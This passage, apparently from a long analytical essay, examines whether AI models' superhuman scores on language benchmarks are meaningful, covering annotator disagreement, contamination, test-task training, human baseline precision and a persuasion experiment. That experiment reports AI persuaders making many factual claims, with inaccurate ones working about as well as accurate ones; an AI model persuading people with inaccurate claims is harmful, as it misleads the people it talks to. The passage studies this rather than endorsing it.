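| True accuracy | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72% |
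| What the theory concludes | at most 91% | at least 92% |

Under the theory, the model counts as superhuman, although it is slightly worse than the people. Averaging many labels preserves any mistake that most annotators share, as majority voting does. The same would happen if the gold labels followed a labelling convention that doesn't match what the texts mean.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten crowd workers said which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 pictures, for which a computer supplied the right answers. The assumptions held. When most workers got the colour wrong, the models always got it right. When most got the shape wrong, the weaker model was right in 58% of cases and the stronger one in 89%. But these models had learned from computer-generated pictures whose contents were already known, and apparently not from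 the workers' labels, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The experiment therefore did not test whether learning from such mistakes breaks the assumption, as it might on SNLI.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions. For SNLI, a few linguists could carefully agree on answers to several hundred items, and researchers could then check how a fine-tuned model answered the ones the original majority got wrong. If the model usually repeated the majority's mistake, researchers could not rely on its certificate.

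Even a sound certificate only compares the model with one annotator picked at random, whereas GLUE's human baseline is a majority vote of five. A model can do better than the average annotator and still do worse than the majority vote.

### Keeping the disagreement

All of this assumes that each item has one true label, which seems doubtful for some items. Štajner's six annotators gave the tweet "Another evening, another cup of coffee" three votes for neutral, two for sadness and one for joy, and it is hard to call any of them mistaken. Štajner checked all the labels by hand and found clear errors in no more than 1% of any annotator's work. Most of the disagreement came from tweets that mixed emotions or that readers could reasonably interpret in different ways. Adding annotators doesn't remove such cases. On average, 17% of tweets had no majority label with three votes per tweet, and 13.5%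 still had none with five.

The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that researchers should treat much of this disagreement as information. Collapsing it into a single gold label hides which items are ambiguous and counts reasonable minority readings as errors. Researchers can instead publish every annotator's label and judge a model by how well it predicts the spread of answers.

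El Assadi and colleagues cite this view with approval, but they also recommend repairing or removing datasets with a kappa below 0.4. The two recommendations partly conflict. A strict threshold would leave benchmarks with few tasks about emotion or other matters on which people really differ. It would also remove the English sentiment task, whose labels seem fine. But Plank's approach can't fix a bad label, and there is no reason to preserve one like the "joy" label that a complaint about being cheated received because of its hashtag.

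Scoring against the spread of answers also makes it easier for a model to beat a person. For the cup of coffee, the target would be 50% neutral, 33% sadness and 17% joy. A model that answers 40%, 40% and 20% misplaces 10% of the total, while a person who answers "neutral" misplaces 50%, because one person gives only one answer. Almost any reasonable model would look superhuman on this measure, so a fair human baseline would have to come from a second group of people, scored on how closely their votes match the first group's.

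## Does the argument apply to models that get only instructions?

The argument still applies to models that get only instructions, but less strongly. Such a model has no obvious advantage over people who get the same instructions, and when El Assadi and colleagues compared the two on 19 tasks, people scored higher on average. But labelled examples raise scores considerably, and a model may have learned from some in training without outsiders knowing. The best evidence against the argument comes from persuasion, where AI beat debating champions who had years of practice and had then been coached.

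### The same instructions for everyone

As part of HUME, El Assadi and colleagues gave nine chat models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same items and written instructions as the human annotators. Neither the models nor the people got labelled examples. The researchers left out clustering because chat models could not reliably sort texts into groups. These are the averages for the remaining tasks:

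| Type of task | Tasks | People | GPT-5 | Best chat model | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| Reranking | 6 | 88.3 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 94.8 |
| Similarity | 6 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| All | 19 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 76.1 | – |

GPT-5 and the people scored about the same on classification. The seven tasks have about 300 items in total, so each average has a standard error of more than two points, roughly ten times the difference between the two averages.

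On the four English classification tasks, people averaged 70.3 and none of the nine chat models got above 71. Jasper, the embedding model whose classifier was trained on labelled examples, averaged 87.1. Jasper has 2 billion parameters and is unlikely to understand English much better than GPT-5. Its 17-point lead over GPT-5 more likely comes from what it learned about the labels, either from those examples or earlier in training. More than half of the lead comes from the emotion task, where GPT-5 matched only 37.5% of the hashtags that serve as gold labels.

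People's ten-point lead on reranking probably doesn't reflect better understanding. An embedding model with only 560 million parameters averaged 94.8, almost 20 points more than GPT-5, so judging which documents are relevant is very unlikely to be beyond GPT-5's ability. El Assadi and colleagues point to a mismatch between chat models, which generate text, and such tasks.

Newer models have surpassed all nine chat models, so the comparison is more useful for judging the argument than for judging current models. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 tests, OLMo 3 32B came within three points of GLUE's workers on MNLI when given only an instruction, and much stronger models are available.

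### What a hundred labelled examples add

If labelling conventions matter, a strong model with only instructions should sometimes lose to a weaker one that has seen labelled examples. Buckmann and Hill (2025) in effect tested this at the Bank of England in *Improving text classification*, using 17 tasks with two to four categories, such as deciding whether a tweet is ironic or a headline is clickbait.

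GPT-4 got only instructions. The weaker model was a compressed version of Llama 2 7B that runs on an ordinary computer. Buckmann and Hill put instructions around each text, ran it through Llama, and took the 4,096 numbers that Llama computes just before it picks its next word. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then turned this list of numbers, e, into a probability that the text belongs to a category:

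p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a · e)))

The labelled examples determine the weights a₀ and a. A penalty on large weights makes the classifier less likely to rely on accidents of a small sample. Llama itself doesn't change. Here are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | GPT-4, instructions only | Classifier, 10 examples | 100 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on atheism | 47 | 67 | 77 | 82 |
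| Clickbait | 72 | 86 | 97 | 99 |
| Irony in tweets | 73 | 70 | 82 | 86 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 69 | 59 | 68 | 72 |
| Film reviews | 92 | 85 | 90 | 91 |
| Central bank statements | 67 | 46 | 58 | 63 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 77 | 69 | 80 | 83 |

Buckmann and Hill conclude that 60 to 75 examples per category are enough for the classifier to beat GPT-4 on most of the datasets. The majority is slim, at nine of 17, and on four datasets the classifier never matched GPT-4.

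The examples made a large difference. Llama averaged 62% when it answered from instructions alone, while the classifier, which used Llama's internal numbers instead of its answers, averaged 80% with 100 examples. Part of this gain may come from using the internal numbers, since they can contain information that the answers leave out.

How much the examples helped depended on the task. The same was true for the people in CLUES, who learned a lot from examples on MNLI and nothing from them on sentiment. The classifier gained most over GPT-4 on atheism and clickbait, where someone has to decide what belongs in each category. It never overtook GPT-4 on film reviews, which is also a sentiment task.

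Buckmann and Hill did this work in late 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model, and they didn't test people. A current model would probably score higher from instructions alone. But a model can't get a convention from instructions that leave it out, however well it reads them. On HUME's emotion task, GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 41.7.

### Test items in the training data

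A model tested with only instructions may already have seen labelled examples in training. These may be the test items themselves, which is contamination, or other examples from the same task or similar tasks. T-Few, for example, had trained on similar tasks before it narrowly beat the crowd workers on RAFT. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and uses "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model towards a benchmark without using the test items.

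If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it. *Task Contamination* (2023) describes a search of the data used to fine-tune two early chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of the RTE task, more than the 20 on which GLUE's workers practised. Vicuna did 10.6% better on RTE than LLaMA, the model it was built from. Alpaca, whose data contained no RTE examples, did only 3.1% better. The 33 examples may not explain all of the difference between these gains, because Vicuna and Alpaca differ in other ways too, but Vicuna's RTE scores were reported as zero-shot even though it had been trained on examples of the task.

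Most developers don't allow such a search. According to *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), most models have no published figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Outsiders can't measure the overlap directly, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior.

One method is to see whether the model can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to chat. The paper gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the correct answer, and none of it had been in the prompt.

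On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from the Chinese company Baidu recited 85.4% of the test, while the other three models recited none of it. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, each of the four models recited between 1.9% and 3.3%.

When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA fell from 98.6 to 14.2. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE would surely have got some of those questions right without having seen them. But the method also misses questions that a model learned from but can't recite word for word.

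Researchers can also reword the test. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original than on a paraphrase, while a model that simply knows the answer should do equally well on both. But rewording can make questions harder for every model, so Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, subtract the drop that they find in a clean model:

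effect = (original − reworded) for the tested model − (original − reworded) for the clean model

They checked this on versions of Llama 2 whose fine-tuning data they knew. The effect averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and −1.2 for models trained only on the benchmark's ordinary training set. They then applied the same method to 47 older public models on four benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text. The median effect was zero. Ranking the models on reworded items gave almost the same order as ranking them on the original items, with a correlation of 0.997.

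That helps anyone choosing between models, but it does little to settle comparisons with people. The method measures models against one another, so it can't distinguish a test that all of them have memorised equally from one that none of them has. Equal contamination would leave the models' order unchanged and still raise all their scores above people's. As the −1.2 shows, the method also doesn't respond to training on a benchmark's own labelled examples, which was the exposure critics originally complained about.

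A model can also keep its advantage when the test is reworded. For each database and programming task in *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made up a secret fact that a model needed to know to answer. Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 on paraphrases, so comparing the two versions would have revealed almost nothing of the advantage. The advantage from knowing a labelling convention might also survive rewording, since the convention concerns how to answer and not how the question is worded.

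Contamination also affects older language benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI's task, as contaminated in seven of ten open models. Contamination has also damaged benchmarks outside language understanding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

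### Practice at the same kind of test

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark breaks no rule. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they found that it distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and fitted this equation to the accuracy A:

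A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of pre-training computation, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models at the same amount of computation.

The lead was 7.3 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The lead fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

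Memorised MMLU questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually check which answer a model rates as the most probable continuation, and the newer models had no lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed for the model to choose from, the newer models did better than the older ones, apparently because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

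This kind of practice isn't obviously unfair in a comparison with people, because most adults have taken multiple-choice tests since school and a model that has hardly seen one starts at a disadvantage. But if training teaches a model where MNLI's makers drew the line between "neutral" and "contradiction", the model has an advantage over a person who got only a page of instructions.

Preparation also affects results on the benchmarks behind the original dispute. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, nine of them language-understanding tasks such as MNLI, RTE, MRPC, Quora and WiC. They tested each model with no examples, then again after fine-tuning it on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set.

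They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. If there are no ties, two benchmarks rank a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models in the same order. Among the language-understanding tasks, τ rose from 0.54 to 0.75 after the fine-tuning, so this fraction rose from about 77% to 88%. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how well each model was prepared for each task. If preparation can change which of two models looks better, it can presumably also change whether a model looks better than a person. Giving people the same preparation would be impractical, because they can't work through 50,000 examples per task.

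### Experts with years of practice

If people lose only because they lack practice, AI should not beat people who have plenty of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this on persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then had a typed conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or a language model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

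The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their instructions were to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The table gives the shift in opinion that people achieved, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved opinion:

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Shift achieved by people | AI's lead |
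|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | none required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | typically about 10,000 conversations at work | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 9 years of competition on average, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours, with feedback | 9.7 | 4.1 |

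Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves and had three weeks' notice. The best persuader could win £1,000. For each conversation, the debaters also earned a bonus that depended on how they did against the AI.

The coaching gave people nearly the kind of training that models get. A tool showed the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion and what the AI would have said in their place. They could also practise against the AI and read its instructions. They improved on their earlier results by about one point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

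Labelling conventions can't explain AI's lead either, because the experiment has no gold labels. The score is the change in participants' own opinions.

Speed explains the lead much better. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

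Speed is part of the AI itself, unlike the 364,000 labelled Quora pairs, and a campaign that uses a chatbot gets that speed too. So although a critic could call this another unequal comparison, it still supports the claim that AI persuades people better in typed conversations. It doesn't show that AI argues better message for message.

AI also outperformed people in an experiment on charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But the canvassers had far more experience of fundraising than of typing, and unlike the debaters, they had no practice conversations in the experiment's format.

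Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Persuading someone is a different skill from reading a text correctly, so a closer comparison is with doctors on a benchmark that involves diagnosing patients from written histories, examination findings and test results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a model did poorly at first but about as well as doctors once it had become familiar with the task. They trained it on one case with the correct diagnosis, then had it answer the other cases repeatedly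 and rewarded it whenever it gave its own most common answer. A lack of practice had made the model look worse than it was, but it reached the doctors' level by practising on the test cases themselves, even if it never saw their answers.

Experts did better against a model on the inference test HANS, where the three linguists scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well close that gap.

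## What can be concluded from a score above the human baseline?

The meaning of a superhuman score depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the aim is to choose between people and a model for a job, each should have all the training they would really get. To find out which learns faster, researchers need to match their training exposure. To find out which understands more, researchers also need to test both on kinds of item that neither has practised. Most superhuman scores on language benchmarks come from comparisons that suit none of these purposes well.

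| Comparison | Example | If the model scores higher | If people score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained people, fine-tuned model | GLUE, SuperGLUE | The model matches this dataset's labels better than newcomers do | People are probably better at the task, since they won with less practice |
| Same instructions and same labelled examples | RAFT | The model got more out of those examples, given what it had learned before | People got more out of them |
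| Same instructions, no examples | HUME's chat models | The model followed the instructions better, unless it had met the task in training | People followed them better, unless the answer format held the model back |
| Experts or well-practised people, any model | ImageNet labellers, debaters | The model does the task better than people who are good at it | Skilled people are still better, whatever crowd workers score |
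| Well-prepared people and model, new kind of item | Linguists and models on HANS | The model's skill carries over better, which is evidence of understanding | People's skill carries over better |

An uneven comparison can still be informative when the side with the disadvantage wins, as people did on WiC.

### Choosing who does a job

A bank that wants to sort its customers' messages into 77 categories should fine-tune the model on every labelled message it has and compare it with clerks who have finished their normal training. Testing the model after training on only 50 examples would tell the bank little, because the bank would never use the model that way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the only aim is to do the task exactly as specified.

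Even then, the higher score doesn't always settle the matter. In an invented example, a clerk sorts 95% of messages correctly at 50 cents each, and a model sorts 93% correctly at 1 cent each. If every mistake costs $5 to put right, the total cost per message is

clerk: 0.50 + 0.05 × 5 = $0.75

model: 0.01 + 0.07 × 5 = $0.36

The bank should choose the model even though it is less accurate. The clerk is the better choice only if a mistake costs more than $24.50.

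A benchmark can also be a poor stand-in for the job. Chollet notes that the winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, are often so specialised that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. The bank should therefore test both the model and its clerks on its own recent messages. The test should also be long enough to show the effects of fatigue. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm doesn't tire over many trials, so a human baseline from a hundred items may overstate how well a clerk would sort a thousand.

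### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet's main argument is that skill is not intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and people reasonably take the skill as a sign of intelligence. The same inference fails for a chess program, whose programmers may have supplied the skill, and for BERT's score on Quora. A person who matched 89% of Quora's labels after seeing 20 examples would be a remarkably quick learner, but BERT trained on 364,000 examples.

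Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In outline, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. "Difficulty" is how far the test goes beyond the training. If the best solution to the training items already solves the test items, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the measure, however high the score. A benchmark whose makers split the items at random into training and test sets would therefore add little, because its test items closely resemble its training items.

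"Priors" are what the system knows about the task at the start. Chollet measures them by the length H of the shortest computer program that solves the task:

priors = (H(solution) − H(solution, given the starting system)) / H(solution)

If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone who could use everything in the starting system would need only another 400 bits, the priors are 0.6. "Experience" uses the same scale and counts the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of training, so repeating a lesson the learner has already absorbed adds nothing.

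Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a person or for BERT, but they show why counting labelled examples isn't enough. Suppose a person starts with priors of 0.9 and gains 0.05 from experience, while a model starts with 0.5 and gains 0.4. They reach the same skill, and the task is equally difficult for both. The person needed an eighth as much new information, but the model scores slightly higher under the formula because its priors and experience add up to 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the person. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, partly because measuring priors is impractical. People and language models don't have similar priors, so by this standard even RAFT, where both got the same 50 examples, doesn't show which is more intelligent.

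RAFT also differs from Chollet's procedure in that it gave people and models the same examples and compared their scores. Chollet would choose a level of skill that both can reach and compare how much experience each needs to get there, on the grounds that "comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison". Nangia and Bowman's results on Quora allow a rough version of this comparison. BERT needed 50 to 250 times as many labelled pairs as the workers to reach their score.

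People may learn a task from fewer examples than a model does and still take longer. Chollet mentions time, computation and energy as other resources a learner could use less of, and a model can easily take less time. Someone would need about six months to read all the Quora training pairs, whereas T-Few trained on a RAFT task in half an hour. Anyone who claims that people or models "learn faster" needs to say which resource they mean.

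Learning quickly is also different from understanding. Someone who took twenty years to learn Russian may understand it much better than a gifted student does after one. Similarly, BERT needed an enormous number of examples, which makes it a slow learner but is only weak evidence that it understood nothing after training.

### Testing for understanding

A benchmark records only performance, so it doesn't directly measure understanding, which is a matter of competence. Firestone draws on studies of vision to offer three pieces of advice for distinguishing competence from performance.

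Researchers can give machines human limits when comparing them with people. Changes to a picture of a cat that are too small for people to see can make a vision model classify it as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues searched for changes that would still fool models looking through a simulated human retina. The altered cats had doglike features that people noticed too, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cats for dogs. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision had therefore come from the limits of the human eye, which the models had lacked.

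Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some models label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo" with high confidence. These models can only pick from a fixed list of labels, so Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels too. The people's choices matched the models' more often than chance.

Finally, researchers can adapt the test to each group being tested. Psychologists who compare how rats and children learn from rewards give the rats water and the children stickers, because identical rewards would make the comparison worse.

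The persuasion experiment with elite debaters followed the first piece of advice by holding AI to roughly human length and speed, and AI's lead disappeared. For language benchmarks, fitting the test to the test-taker seems more useful. A page of clear guidelines may teach a person what a model learns from a thousand labelled items, so equal training can take different forms as long as neither side loses points for not knowing the rule. Researchers could train people and the model in whatever way suits each until their scores stop rising, and then compare them. The five people who trained on 3,000 images for ImageNet come closest to this.

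Even after thorough preparation, both people and models could learn accidental cues in the dataset that have nothing to do with understanding, so the test needs items of a new kind. Declerck and colleagues describe an example from semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. BART and T5 were very accurate on sentences like those they had trained on, but Yao and Koller found in 2022 that the models' accuracy fell almost to zero on sentences with a more complex structure. A person who had understood the simpler sentences would surely have managed some of the more complex ones.

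Current models still fail such tests, but by much less. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants, some about text and some about pictures. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right, but on average they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of the groups.

That drop sounds worse than it is. A model that slips at random on 3% of questions would get all four variants right in about 89% of the groups (0.97⁴), as would an equally careless person. The top models also got at least one variant right in every group, so they don't seem to have been missing whole skills. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers across all 18 tested models involved visual perception, so the results are even weaker evidence that the models fail to understand language.

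Declerck and colleagues would also require a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. Explanations can expose a shortcut, but they are hard to score automatically. Camburu and colleagues found that a model could give contradictory explanations for the same input. Declerck and colleagues also accept that a system may give a right answer with a wrong explanation. A good explanation adds some evidence of understanding, but a test on new items is harder to pass by luck.

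A score above the human baseline does not show whether a model thinks like a person. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" performance, which means scoring as well as people, from "human-like" behaviour, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about the same things. They asked 117 people to answer 30 items from each of nine benchmarks about social, moral and everyday reasoning. On average, people's answers agreed with the gold labels only 69.7% of the time.

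On one of the nine, about whether a remark is supportive, people matched the label 45% of the time, less than the 50% they would get by guessing. People rated "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as fairly supportive, at 69 out of 100 on average, but its gold label is "unsupportive". A model that matched 60% of these labels would score above the human baseline largely because it disagreed with people. Participants answered on a slider instead of choosing a label, which may have changed some answers. Ying and colleagues, like Plank, would score models against the whole spread of human answers when a judgment has no correct answer beyond what people think.

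### Showing that a test is unfair doesn't show that people are better

Critics can make the opposite mistake and conclude from a flawed comparison that the model did worse than humans. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns researchers against implying that the best models are much less capable than they are. Bowman helped make both GLUE's human baseline and SuperGLUE, and had considered the critics' objections.

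One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added misleading sentences to SQuAD's passages. On the harder version of the altered test, the best system they studied got an F1 of 39, compared with 81 on the ordinary test. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, had reached 69, yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems. The papers Bowman criticises for this include Linzen's 2020 paper, an important source for the argument about unequal training.

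Research on language models often lags behind the newest models. In a sample of ten papers analysing pre-trained models at a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that studied a model released after summer 2019, and five that studied only BERT. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it had few examples, while DeBERTa reached 96%.

Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a model's failure should say

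- what kind of model failed,
- whether it is much weaker than the best models of the day, and
- whether someone set up the test to trick that model or a similar one.

BERT failed on nearly all the HANS pairs that break the shared-words rule, which McCoy and colleagues wrote to defeat a shortcut they suspected models like BERT of using. The result is good evidence about what BERT had learned from MNLI. But BERT dates from 2018 and far stronger models exist, so the result is weak evidence about a model from 2026.

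The detail about tricks also matters for tests of understanding on new items. If researchers keep only the items that a model gets wrong, that model will score 0%, however capable it is. They could also give a competent reader a score of 0% by keeping only the items where that reader disagrees with the majority, which careful readers sometimes do for good reasons. For the comparison to be fair, researchers have to choose new items without looking at the mistakes of either the model or the people.

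Critics can also be too generous to people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", a word the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. The human results on HANS help correct that picture, since even carefully screened crowd workers averaged only 76%.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees a model working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the model is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

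An unfair comparison between a model and people is not evidence that either understands more than the other.

### How precise is a human score?

The rough range of 83% to 95% for people's accuracy on BoolQ comes from adding and subtracting two standard errors. That method works poorly for scores near 0% or 100%, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval. For a score p on n items it runs from the lower to the upper value of

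( p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.89 and n = 100, this becomes

(0.909 ± 0.064) / 1.038

or about 81% to 94%. The best system's 92.4% is still inside that range, so it may have no real lead.

But a large lead can't be ruled out either, because people answered only a hundred questions. The system answered all 3,245, so its score has a standard error of only about 0.5 points. Combined with the human score's standard error of 3.1 points, that gives a 95% interval for the system's lead of 3.4 ± 6.2 points. The interval runs from nearly 3 points behind to nearly 10 ahead, so "no significant difference" here means that the measurement was too imprecise to tell whether the system is ahead.

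Asking more questions would have solved this cheaply. If the true lead is 3.4 points, people would have to answer about 780 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. Researchers can do this calculation, called a power analysis, before they hire anyone.

The interval doesn't include chance variation in which people took part, only in which questions they got, and the choice of people can matter more. The three annotators who sorted app descriptions into IFLYTEK's 119 categories scored 50%, 54% and 80%. They averaged 61%, but with only three people whose scores differ that much, the 95% interval for the average person's score runs from about 21% to 100%.

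### What researchers report about their baselines

Readers can do these calculations only if researchers publish the details. Declerck and colleagues and *STREAM (ChemBio)* both call for researchers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under. *STREAM* is about disclosure, while Declerck and colleagues also want to change the tests. They recommend using different documents in the training and test sets, balancing easy and hard items, replacing test items from time to time, and training and paying participants better.

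STREAM is stricter in requiring developers to report any differences between the test people took and the test the AI took. A company that followed this rule would have to report that people were given 20 training examples and the model 364,000. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and give some other point of reference.

Declerck and colleagues also go further in asking for every annotator's answers. Anyone could then recalculate the human score by majority vote or by average, or check whether a model's lead comes from items on which people disagree. Neither set of recommendations requires people and models to get the same labelled examples. Declerck and colleagues come closest when they compare training people properly with the effort that goes into improving systems.

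Whether models outscore humans can depend on how the humans were tested. In *HumanVQA*, people answered questions about pictures under four viewing conditions. They got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 13 of 20 models scored higher. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, their score rose to 81.0%, which 6 of the same models beat. On a test of spotting small details in large images, the test's creators had reported a human score of 98.95%, but HumanVQA's participants, who saw the images at a fixed size on their screens, scored no more than 60.6%.

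Most published work leaves such details out. Of the 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline in the same study's audit, 28 didn't give the number of people behind it. (The people may still have worked under careful conditions, but nobody can tell from the reports.)

Reporting is little better in related fields. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. Of these papers, 15% didn't give the number of items, 23% didn't give the number of annotators, and none used a power analysis to choose the number of items. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three leading developers' reports from spring 2025. The reports included several of the details listed in STREAM, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the three.

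The 2026 persuasion study is one exception. It reported its debaters' experience, hours of preparation, coaching and pay, and these details make AI's lead over them hard to dismiss. The study shows that a careful human baseline is possible, though few benchmark makers could afford one on that scale.

### Questions to ask about a superhuman score

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test with over 200 questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its makers wrote it to show that people with no more than high-school knowledge could still beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and for a time the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Fable, with 81.9%. By November 2026 the team had crossed out the statement that people outperform every tested model and the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's heading. These edits imply that some model has passed the human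 baseline. A reader could ask the following questions about that result or any other superhuman score.

1. What is the score supposed to show? Nobody earns a living by answering SimpleBench's questions, so a higher score matters mainly as evidence that the model understands everyday situations. That is the hardest conclusion to support.

2. Who were the people, and how many took part? Nine non-specialists are enough to show that ordinary people can do the test, but not to fix their average within a few points. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%. A model with 86% would then not be clearly ahead of people. Claude Fable, with 81.9%, was never clearly behind them either, so the old claim that people were still winning was just as shaky.

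3. What had each side seen before the test? SimpleBench has no large training set, so no model could fine-tune on thousands of its questions as BERT did on Quora's. But some of the questions are public, and developers can train models on similar puzzles. The team has also tried a prompt written to raise models' scores on this particular test. If the winning model used such a prompt, people should get the same hint, since anyone who expects a trick question will read it more carefully.

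4. How did the makers choose the questions? They wanted questions on which people beat the models of the day, which gave people an advantage from the start. This makes the models' later success more impressive. It also means that the earlier human lead was a poor guide to how people and models compare on ordinary questions.

5. Are the gold labels right, and would careful people agree on them? A trick question can have a second defensible reading. A few people who didn't write the questions could answer them without a time limit and then discuss every item on which they disagreed with the label.

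6. Does the lead survive on new items? Someone could write three fresh variants of each question, changing the names, the objects and the order of events, and give them to the winning model and to a new group of perhaps fifty people. If the model's score fell much further than theirs, it had probably learned something about SimpleBench's questions that doesn't carry over to other situations.
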